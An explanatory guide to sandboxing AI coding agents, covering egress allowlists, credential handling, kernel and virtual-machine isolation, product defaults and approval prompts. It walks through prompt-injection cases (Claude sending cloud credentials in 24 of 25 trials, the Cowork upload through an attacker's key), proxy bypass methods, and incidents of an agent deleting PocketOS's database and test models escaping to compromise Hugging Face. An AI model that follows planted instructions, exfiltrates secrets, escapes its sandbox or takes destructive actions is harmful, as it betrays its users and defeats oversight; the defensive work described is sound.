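An agent that reads a secret can do much more harm if it can also send the secret somewhere. The rule is to block all network connections except those to named destinations that the task needs. Security engineers call a limit on where data can go an egress control, and the list of permitted destinations an allowlist.

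Willison describes an example attack that OpenAI uses to warn users. An agent reads planted instructions to run a script and report the output, and the script sends the project's latest commit to an outside address. To guard against such attacks, OpenAI leaves Codex's internet access off by default. Users who turn it on can start from an empty allowlist, choose a preset list of sites for downloading software packages, or allow all sites.

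A planted instruction can also reach the agent through the user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials.

The result shows a weakness in defences that rely on the model, though it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general, because all the trials used the same prompt. These defences mostly work by detecting instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft reliably. Making the credentials folder unreadable or blocking the connection would have done so.

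Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt on Slack, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

File and network limits also depend on each other, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents them as a pair. An agent without network limits could send out any file it can read, and one without file limits could write a script that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network limits no longer apply.

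### What a permitted domain permits

Claude Cowork had an allowlist, and an outsider still found a way to steal data from it. The attack, which Anthropic has since blocked, had four steps:

1. The user's project folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions, which told it to read other files in the folder.
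3. It uploaded those files through Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The software that checked outgoing connections saw that the destination was `api.anthropic.com` and let the upload through.

Cowork needs that domain to send requests to the model. The allowlist worked correctly, but it checked only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy, a program that inspects the agent's requests before they reach the network. The proxy accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the credential issued for that Cowork session, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. The proxy has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

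Allowing a domain allows every function reachable there, so a developer should ask whether each domain on the list accepts uploads and whether an attacker could have an account on it.

Letting an agent download packages can also let it publish them, depending on the registry. Python's package index, PyPI, uses different addresses for downloads and uploads, so a developer can permit only downloads. The npm registry, which serves JavaScript packages, uses `registry.npmjs.org` for both. An agent that can reach it might therefore publish a project's private code as a package if an attacker supplied a publishing key.

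OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that would block this upload by limiting the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information rather than send it. A GET request can still carry a short secret in the web address, and an attacker who could see the requests arriving at a permitted site could read it.

GitHub is harder to make safe. Magpie's allowlist includes `github.com` and `api.github.com` because agents working on open-source projects often need them. Magpie removes the user's GitHub keys from sandboxed commands, so those commands can't post under the user's name. But an attacker could plant a key to another GitHub account, as in the attack on Cowork, and probably use it to send out the project's files. According to its documentation, Magpie reduces the risk to the project's own files but doesn't eliminate it.

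Developers can sometimes shorten the list of permitted sites by changing a tool so that it needs less access. Magpie's documentation checks used to visit every external link, which required permission for many sites. The project switched the link checker to an offline mode that only examines links between local files, then deleted those sites from the list.

### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves a program's right to use a service, such as a password or an access key. It is safest to give the agent none. If a task needs one, the credential should grant as little access as possible, for as short a time as possible.

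In April 2026, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

The agent had used an access key for Railway, the company that hosted the database. In Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane of PocketOS says his company created the key only to add and remove web addresses. The key could also delete storage volumes, and Crane says Railway gave no warning of this. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's system asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

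The risk from a key therefore depends on everything it can do, whatever its intended purpose. A key limited to web addresses could not have deleted the database. Backups under a separate account would have reduced the damage even with an overly powerful key.

Willison recommends giving agents credentials for test systems, where damage stays contained, and setting a low spending limit on any credential that can cost money. When he let Claude Code deploy programs on the hosting service Fly.io, he created a separate organisation for that one investigation, with a $5 budget. He issued a key that could only create or change applications inside that organisation.

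If the agent has to use a real service, the key can stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends a proxy that adds the key to each request after the request leaves the agent's environment. The agent can use the service without having the key, so it can't copy the key into a file or send it to someone. In Claude Code's variation, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key only for hosts the user has named.

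But hiding a key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If PocketOS had used such a proxy with the same powerful key, the agent could still have deleted the database. Either the key has to have narrow permissions, or the proxy has to block dangerous requests.

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. Cowork keeps the user's main credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a weaker credential for each session. The user can cancel it without affecting any others.

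Environment variables often contain access keys too, and blocking access to files does not hide them. Magpie's policy removes ten such variables from sandboxed commands, including those that hold keys for GitHub, Amazon's cloud services and Anthropic.

Magpie keeps credentials away from the agent, with one exception. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, runs outside the sandbox because it needs the developer's login. The agent can freely run commands that only read, such as viewing a pull request, but needs the developer's approval for commands that change something, such as merging one. The policy also forbids the command that prints the login key. This arrangement is practical but fragile, since somebody has to keep a long list of commands up to date.

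### Packages and project settings

A folder that a developer has just downloaded can contain instructions for the agent's own software. Claude Code, for example, reads a settings file in the project, which can define hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Hooks are useful in a trusted project, but in a stranger's project they let the stranger run commands on the developer's computer.

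Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a new folder, but it used to read the project's settings before showing the prompt. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind. In the simplest, if a developer had downloaded a project to review a proposed change and started Claude Code there, the attacker's command would have run before the prompt appeared.

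Anthropic's fix was to wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from an unknown computer on the internet, even though the files are already on the local disk.

Accepting a folder shouldn't let the project change the agent's limits either. Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn off the file restrictions or set where the proxy sends real credentials. Only the user or an administrator can change those settings.

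Software packages raise a similar problem. Installing one can run scripts written by its author, and the tests then run the package's code. Teams usually reduce the risk by fixing the exact version of each package, so that a new and possibly malicious release doesn't arrive unnoticed. Magpie normally waits seven days before adopting a new release of the programs its sandbox depends on, which gives other people time to discover problems. But it always installs the latest version of Claude Code, because each release may contain security fixes.

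Pinning a package's version doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a package with harmless code can still include a documentation file with instructions for an agent. An approved tool can also return untrusted text if it fetches content from elsewhere, such as a connector that loads a stranger's README file from GitHub.

Tools that run on another company's servers need particular caution because their owner can change them at any time after a developer has approved them. With a local tool, the developer can read the code and keep it unchanged. Anthropic suggests trying unknown remote tools on made-up data first.

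### An example: fixing a bug in a web application

Suppose an agent has to fix the online shop's catalogue bug from earlier, where page two starts with the wrong product. The shop is a Python web application with a database, a payment provider and a GitHub repository. Every command and file operation runs inside a container, while the harness runs outside it and calls the model.

A strict policy for this job might look like this:

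| Resource | The agent can use | The agent cannot use |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The project, Python and the installed packages | The developer's home directory, the real `.env` file |
| Writing | The project and a temporary folder | Git's hooks and settings, the agent's own settings, everything else |
| Network | Connections between programs inside the container | All outside addresses |
| Credentials | The password of a test database | Keys for GitHub, the live database, the hosting service and the payment provider |

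Because the harness stays outside, the container doesn't need access to the model provider's address. This avoids the problem Cowork had with `api.anthropic.com`, at least for code that the agent runs.

The policy would interrupt an ordinary bug fix at several points, but the developer can prepare for nearly all of them:

| Step | What blocks it | What to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report on GitHub | Network rule | A copy of the report in the project folder |
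| Install the packages | Network and write rules | A container with the packages already installed |
| Start the application | Read rule, because the real `.env` is missing | A `.env` file with test values |
| Reproduce the bug | Credential rule, because the live catalogue is out of reach | A test database with 25 invented products |
| Run a test that takes a payment | Network and credential rules | A stand-in for the payment provider that returns fixed replies |
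| Edit the code and run the tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Install a Git hook that checks the code's style | Write rule | The style check as an ordinary command |
| Send the fix to GitHub | Network and credential rules | A developer who reviews the diff and sends it |

The test database needs only 25 products because the shop shows ten on a page. Two full pages and a partial third are enough to reproduce the bug and check that the fix also works on the last page. If the bug appeared only with the shop's real data, the developer could copy in the relevant records with customer details removed.

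Preparing the packages takes the most work. The developer can build the container with the internet on, install the exact versions listed by the project, and turn the internet off before the agent starts. OpenAI does this in the cloud version of Codex, which installs the packages in a setup phase with network access and then runs the agent in a separate phase. The setup phase runs the packages' installation scripts while the network is open, so it should not contain valuable secrets either.

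Sometimes the agent will need a package that isn't installed. The safest response is for it to stop and name the package, so that the developer can add it and rebuild the container. If this happens often, the developer could permit downloads from PyPI through a proxy. The agent could then install a malicious package, but with no valuable credentials in the container and no other network access, that package could do little beyond damaging the project.

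Suppose the bug report contains a hidden instruction to collect all passwords and send them to an outside address. Copying the report into the project doesn't make it safe, so the agent may well follow the instruction. But it would find only the test password, and the connection would fail.

An attacker could still ask the agent for something the policy permits, such as a change to the shop's login page that lets anyone in. Anthropic warns that no form of isolation prevents this if the agent can write to the project. The attack works only if the change gets past the tests and the developer who reads the diff. Keeping the fix small helps the developer, because a change to the login page should look suspicious in a patch for the product catalogue.

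The final step carries a further risk because many projects automatically run their tests on another computer whenever someone sends new code to GitHub. That computer may have internet access and keys for the live shop, even though the agent's container had neither. The developer should therefore read the diff before sending the code, not just before merging it, and keep live keys off the computer that runs the tests.

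## How does a sandbox enforce limits on running code?

The strict policy for the shop's catalogue bug works only if something other than the model enforces it.

To open a file or send data, a running program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes either block some of these calls or pass them to a different kernel. Others run the code in a language that gives it no way to make them.

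Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host (the real computer and its software) the confined code can still reach. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts them by whether the boundary lies in a language's runtime, in the host's kernel, or around a virtual machine with its own kernel.

### Limits inside the programming language

A harness could run the agent's Python in its own interpreter and remove dangerous built-in functions, such as `open`, which opens files, and `__import__`, which loads modules. This can prevent accidents, but it doesn't stop an attacker, because code can recover the removed functions. Every Python value is linked to its class, and that class is linked to others. Even an empty list leads to classes the interpreter has already loaded, and some of those lead back to the removed functions. Code that escapes this way has all the harness's access, including its keys.

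WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside another program (originally a web browser), enforces much stronger limits. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding program gives it. If none of those functions opens files, the WebAssembly program cannot open files. The runtime that executes it is still an ordinary program on the host, so a flaw in the runtime could expose everything the runtime can access.

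WebAssembly suits short calculations better than software projects, which usually need a shell, a test runner and perhaps a database. Of the 21 sandboxes Prasakis lists besides his own, two use a language runtime to isolate code, and neither has the interactive shell that command-line coding agents need.

### Limits in the host's kernel

An operating-system sandbox runs ordinary programs and has the kernel refuse what the policy forbids. On macOS, this is the job of Seatbelt, a framework that comes with the system. The harness writes a policy as text and passes it to a program called `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under that policy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows a simplified version of the policy that Codex generates. For the shop, it would begin like this:

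```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
```

The second line blocks everything that no other line allows. The third lets the command read any file, and the fourth lets it write to the project. A working policy needs more lines, such as one that lets the command start other programs.

Linux sandboxes usually combine several kernel features. A namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system. A process in a new network namespace, for instance, has no connection to the outside unless somebody creates one. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and starts a command in them.

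Landlock restricts what a process can do with files without changing its view of the disk. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions allowed in each, and the kernel applies the list to that process and to every program it starts. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any.

Seccomp filters system calls. It can check which call a program makes and any plain numbers passed with it, but not a file path or network address, because the program passes only the location of these in memory. So it can block all new network connections, but it can't allow one website and refuse another.

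Codex has used more than one combination of Linux sandboxing features. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described a version that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed bubblewrap and seccomp.

Even with all these features, the confined code still runs on the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could give the code control of the whole machine. The same is true of ordinary containers, such as Docker's, which use namespaces and have their own files.

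A careless exception to a sandbox's rules can do as much damage as a kernel flaw. Docker, for example, accepts commands through a Unix socket, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use this socket effectively gives it access to the host, because Docker runs outside the sandbox and will start a container with access to any host files the command requests.

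### A second kernel

gVisor places a substitute kernel between a container and the host. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, it intercepts all of the container's system calls and handles them in a sandboxed kernel of its own. gVisor itself still uses the host's kernel, but for a smaller range of requests. An attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another way past the limits on gVisor's own process. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that its chat service, claude.ai, runs on the company's servers.

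A virtual machine goes further by giving the code its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor, with help from the processor, keeps this guest system's memory separate from the host's. Code that exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel takes over only the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices that connect the two systems. If the host shares a folder with the guest, the code can damage that folder without escaping.

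A microVM is a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel and few virtual devices, so it has less to load and fewer parts that an attacker could exploit. Amazon runs its Lambda service on Firecracker microVMs. Kata Containers does something similar for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines.

A separate kernel alone does not determine which sandbox is best. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers but does not rank them against Seatbelt, because which is stronger depends on the attack. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reviewed 14 sandboxes for coding agents, from containers to microVMs, and found a way each type can fail. They also note that isolation protects the host but not the credentials and files inside the sandbox.

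### What the isolation costs

Published comparisons describe these costs mostly in words:

| Boundary | Start-up and running costs | What may not work |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python built-ins | Almost none | Packages that need the missing functions |
| WebAssembly | Loading the runtime and the program | Programs without a WebAssembly version |
| Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp | Low, with no second kernel in memory | Docker, many database drivers |
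| gVisor | Starting a container, slower system calls | Programs that need Linux features gVisor lacks |
| MicroVM | Starting a small kernel, memory for the guest | Native Mac programs |
| Full virtual machine | Starting a complete system, more memory for the guest | Native Mac programs, if the guest runs Linux |

Anthropic ranks its own three designs the same way, with the operating-system sandbox in Claude Code quickest to start and the full virtual machine in Cowork slowest, but gives no start times. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) compares gVisor and Kata Containers without measuring either, and notes that gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. It would probably slow down a test suite that opens thousands of small files.

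In the AgentCgroup measurements, starting the container and the agent took roughly a third to a half of the total time. Isolation accounts for only part of this, because the agent would have to start even without a sandbox, and loading a large set of project files takes time in any container. Keeping a pool of sandboxes already running can shorten the wait, although idle sandboxes use memory.

Incompatible tools may bother developers more than slow starts. Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, a file-monitoring program that the JavaScript test runner Jest can use. On a Mac, some sandboxed tools, such as GitHub's `gh`, may reject valid security certificates.

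Network isolation can also break tests that never contact the internet. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, each command has its own `localhost`, the address a computer uses for itself, so the tests can't reach the shop's test database if it's running outside the sandbox. The command that runs the tests has to start the database too.

### One package installation, step by step

Suppose the agent is working on the shop with Claude Code on Linux, and the developer has turned on the sandbox with a strict allowlist that contains no domains. The model requests `pip install babel` to add Babel, a package for formatting dates and prices. The shop's Python packages are in the project folder, so the sandbox allows the installer, pip, to write there.

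1. **The harness builds the policy.** It combines the user's settings with its own rules into a list of folders the command may write to, files it may not read, and domains it may contact.

2. **The harness starts bubblewrap, which starts pip.** In a much simplified form, the command is now:

   ```
   bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
         --unshare-net pip install babel
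   ```

The first option makes the whole disk visible but read-only. The second makes the project writable again, and `--unshare-net` gives the command a network namespace with no connection to the outside. These limits are in place before pip runs, and they also apply to every program it starts.

3. **pip asks for the package.** The only way out is through a proxy that the harness runs outside the sandbox. The harness has set environment variables that tell programs to use the proxy, and a small relay program carries the traffic to it. pip follows those variables and asks the proxy to connect to `pypi.org`.

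4. **The proxy refuses.** It compares the name with the allowlist, finds no match, and returns the error code 403. Without the strict setting, the command would wait while a person or a classifier decided.

5. **pip fails and the harness returns the output.** After several attempts, pip typically reports that it found no matching version of Babel. Taken alone, this message could lead the model to conclude that it had misspelt the name. Claude Code therefore adds the name of the blocked host to the result.

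A program that ignored the proxy variables would fail differently. It would try to connect directly and report that the network was unreachable or that it could not look up the host's name, even if the host were on the allowlist. This is why many database drivers do not work in this sandbox.

Even with a strict allowlist, Claude Code normally lets the model request the same command again outside the sandbox, subject to approval. If the retry goes ahead, pip and any installation script in the package run with the developer's full access. Adding PyPI's two download domains to the allowlist would let the installation work inside the sandbox. Developers can also turn off the retry with a separate setting.

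Other products can handle the same request differently. With Cursor's default settings, the installation can succeed inside the sandbox because PyPI is on a built-in list of permitted sites. Codex asks for approval because its commands have no network access. Gemini CLI's default Mac policy allows all network connections, but its newer sandbox for individual tools can recognise an installation command before running it and ask for extra permissions.

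### How current products differ

The table shows the products' default behavior. It is based on the companies' own documentation, the latest of which dates from the months shown.

| Product | Mechanism | Default state | Network default | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, its own sandbox on Windows | On | Blocked | September 2026 |
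| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Off | Once on, no domains without approval | October 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | Full virtual machine | On | Allowlist | May 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt, containers, gVisor or a Windows sandbox | Off until the user enables it | Open in the default Mac policy | August 2026 |
| Cursor | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux | On for shell commands in the recommended mode | Built-in list of permitted domains | November 2026 |

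Gemini CLI's entry describes the sandbox around the whole program. Google's guide gives instructions for turning off the separate sandbox for individual tools but does not specify whether it is on by default.

Gemini CLI's default Mac policy limits where a command can write, but lets it read most files and contact any address. The policy could stop an agent from wiping the developer's home directory, but not from sending out a password file. Someone worried about theft needs one of the stricter policies that Google provides.

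Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* gives "deny" as the default rule for unlisted network destinations, but Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the default network setting adds a long list of exceptions. Most are sites for downloading packages and development tools, but the list includes GitHub and the npm registry, which can also accept uploads. Users can switch to a setting that permits only the domains they have listed themselves.

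In Codex, turning on network access for commands lets them reach the entire internet. To allow only certain domains, the user also has to turn on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default.

Codex also protects a project's whole `.git` folder from sandboxed commands. Committing writes to that folder, so the agent needs approval to commit. Claude Code and Cursor protect only certain parts, such as Git's hooks and settings, which lets an agent commit its work but leaves more of the repository open to damage.

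On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox assigns a low trust level to the files it needs to write, and the files keep that level after the session ends.

Turning on a sandbox doesn't guarantee that commands will run in one. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, though one setting makes it stop instead. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a standard security setting prevents bubblewrap from working until the user adds an exception. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex displays a warning when it can't find bubblewrap and tries a bundled copy.

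Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory, which the sandbox should block. Typing the file-creation command at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually doesn't test the sandbox, because commands from that prompt normally run outside it. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox limits.

### Should the agent itself be inside?

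Claude Code's harness runs outside its sandbox and confines each shell command separately. This keeps the user interface responsive and lets the harness grant exceptions. But according to Anthropic, a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can lead the harness to run a command without the sandbox.

Cowork originally ran the whole agent loop inside its virtual machine. Nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to its limits, so the agent couldn't get one, whatever instructions it received. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside.

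Anthropic says that moving the harness out of the virtual machine had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. That is plausible as long as the harness can't run the agent's commands directly on the host. Anthropic also moved out local MCP servers, which supply some of the agent's tools. It now treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they can do.

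Anthropic offers the software behind its shell sandbox as a separate package that can wrap all of Claude Code, so that the file tools, hooks and MCP servers run within the same boundary. The agent then needs a connection to the model from inside the sandbox, and often a credential as well. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

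SideKernel, the sandbox that Prasakis built for Macs, runs Claude Code inside a microVM and uses a proxy on the host to keep Claude Code's login outside the microVM. It also has a switch that blocks all traffic except to `api.anthropic.com`. The Cowork theft used that domain, so the same attack could work here unless the proxy rejects requests that carry someone else's key.

### Disposable and lasting environments

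A disposable sandbox is deleted after the task, along with any malicious package or background process in it. Anthropic's chat service uses a new file system for each session. Podala Narasimha recommends the same for code that agents write, because a shared sandbox could carry harmful content from one user to the next. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users who must not share data.

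In a survey by Prasakis, 8 of the 33 current and former sandbox users complained about having to set everything up from scratch. SideKernel starts a new microVM for each session, but its `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions. If a user saves after installing a malicious package, the next microVM will contain it too.

A safer compromise is to start each task from an image that a person has built and checked, then discard all changes to the image when the task ends. The project folder still has to be kept because it contains the agent's work. If a file in that folder contains a harmful instruction, it will still be there in the new sandbox, and the agent may read it again in the next session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more notes and memory between sessions.

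### Security updates that arrive late

When a sandbox uses the host's kernel, an ordinary system update fixes the kernel for both the host and the sandbox. A virtual machine's kernel and gVisor each need their own updates. Developers can easily forget these updates, especially if the sandbox works well and starts from an image they built months ago.

SideKernel accepts only one exact version each of its Linux kernel and starting file system, identified by hashes (numbers computed from their contents). Podala Narasimha's example configuration does the same with a container image. This prevents anyone from quietly replacing the files, but it also blocks security fixes until a developer changes the hash. Kernel fixes take even longer to reach a persistent virtual machine, which usually has to restart before it uses a new kernel.

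The harness needs updates as well. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.285, a downloaded project's settings could re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user had disabled in their own settings. Updating the kernel does not fix this weakness in those versions.

### Isolation that hides the agent from security staff

Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs and file changes. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't track what the agent was doing. The agent runs in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as one process, and the monitoring software can't inspect the programs inside it.

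Cowork can export event logs for administrators to collect afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that these logs are not the same as live monitoring, since they may arrive only after the damage is done. Commands run under Seatbelt or bubblewrap are easier to monitor because they remain ordinary processes on the host.

Some sandboxes have built-in monitoring. Docker Sandboxes, a free microVM product, lists the domains the code has contacted and lets the user block them while the code runs. SideKernel does not yet record connections or activity inside the microVM.

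### Services on the other side of the boundary

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test left their sandbox and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident shows that the services a sandbox is permitted to use are part of its boundary.

The proxy that checks network requests is also part of the boundary, and companies often write their own. Anthropic reports that established components such as hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable across its products, while its own allowlist proxy let the stolen Cowork files through. The company advises other developers to be wary of custom components because far fewer attackers have tested them.

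A program may also be able to get around a check on host names. Claude Code's proxy can normally read only the host name that a program supplies, because the rest of the connection is encrypted. Some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program could give the proxy the name of a permitted site, then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could detect this, but every program in the sandbox would have to trust that proxy's certificate.

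A permitted domain name can also lead somewhere unsafe, because whoever controls the domain can point it to an address inside the company's network or to the address where cloud machines get their credentials. Claude Code's proxy looks up each permitted name and refuses it if it leads only to the machine itself or to that credentials address, but it accepts other private addresses. Codex's optional proxy blocks private addresses by default. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the name could lead to a different address by the time the connection opens. It recommends an additional network-level control for anyone who expects such attacks.

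### How many people use a sandbox?

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never done so. The 35 could give several reasons:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 |
| Benefit not worth the effort | 9 |
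| The agent's built-in sandbox is enough | 7 |
| Seemed too difficult | 4 |

Prasakis recruited people for the informal survey through his professional network, a start-up community and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower.

On the other hand, the survey did not count people who relied on their agent's built-in sandbox. Adding the seven who gave that reason would raise the share to 49%. Some of them may be mistaken, however, because most people in the survey used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

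Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network connections, seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox, and four said that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Prasakis designed SideKernel to address these complaints and compared it with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests, such as whether an installed package was still there after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12.

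These scores show which features each product has. Prasakis did not measure speed or memory use. He wrote and ran the tests himself and based them on the problems SideKernel was meant to solve, so a high score for SideKernel is unsurprising. The result for Docker Sandboxes is more informative, because he had no stake in it. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and it has run only on Macs with M1 and M4 chips.

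## When should a person or a classifier approve an action?

A sandbox can stop the shop agent from downloading Babel, but it can't tell whether the developer would want the package. A person or another model has to decide whether to make an exception. Without a sandbox, the same question comes up for almost every command. Coding agents use four main methods to answer it:

| Method | How it works | Typical error |
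|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | A person approves or rejects each action | The person approves a harmful action without reading it properly |
| Command rules | The harness compares the command's text with a list | A permitted command does something its text doesn't show |
| Classifier | A model judges each action | The model treats a vague request as permission |
| Approval at the sandbox's edge | Anything within the limits runs, and only exceptions need a decision | Harm within the limits goes unnoticed |

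The evidence favours combining human and classifier approval. People are poor at reviewing long series of commands, so it makes sense to let the sandbox handle routine work and a classifier handle many of the exceptions. A person can then concentrate on the few actions that would be hard to undo.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but showed a permission prompt before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97% in August. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

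But an approval rate doesn't measure how often reviewers make mistakes, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A careless reviewer who rejected 70 requests at random would approve 93% and probably let through four or five of the harmful ones.

To measure approval errors, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

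Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the classifier. Still, the drop during long sessions is good evidence of fatigue, and the low rate at the start suggests that showing fewer prompts would not be enough to make people review carefully.

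For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, they probably overstate how careful people are.

Experienced users of Claude Code automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, according to Anthropic, but they also interrupt the agent more. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% with experience, and interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. These users seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching can work if the agent drifts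 off course slowly, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds, which left little time to interrupt it.

### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, but the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

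The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four types of prompt:

| The prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
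| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. In ordinary work, far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe, so people would probably be less suspicious and miss more of the unsafe ones.

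The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Answering fifty of them would take a developer about 28 minutes instead of 14, so they are practical only if there are few.

### Why command rules are weak

A developer who is tired of approval prompts can write a rule that permits certain commands in advance. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets users allow, forbid or require approval for commands that start with particular words and would run outside the sandbox.

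Checking a command's text against rules protects less than limiting what a process can do, because the text often doesn't determine the effect. Even a rule that permits only `pytest` lets the agent run any code it puts in the test files. Many programs also read settings when they start, and Docker describes attacks in which planted instructions change those settings so that a familiar, permitted command later runs the attacker's code.

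Rules that forbid specific commands can miss other ways of doing the same thing. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a Python script from deleting them. An operating-system sandbox checks any attempt to delete a file, whichever program makes it.

Many people write very broad rules. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions turned off.

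According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the company considered a more detailed list of permitted commands but built a sandbox instead, so that commands could run automatically without network access. Command rules can still help prevent accidents, for instance by requiring approval for every `git push`.

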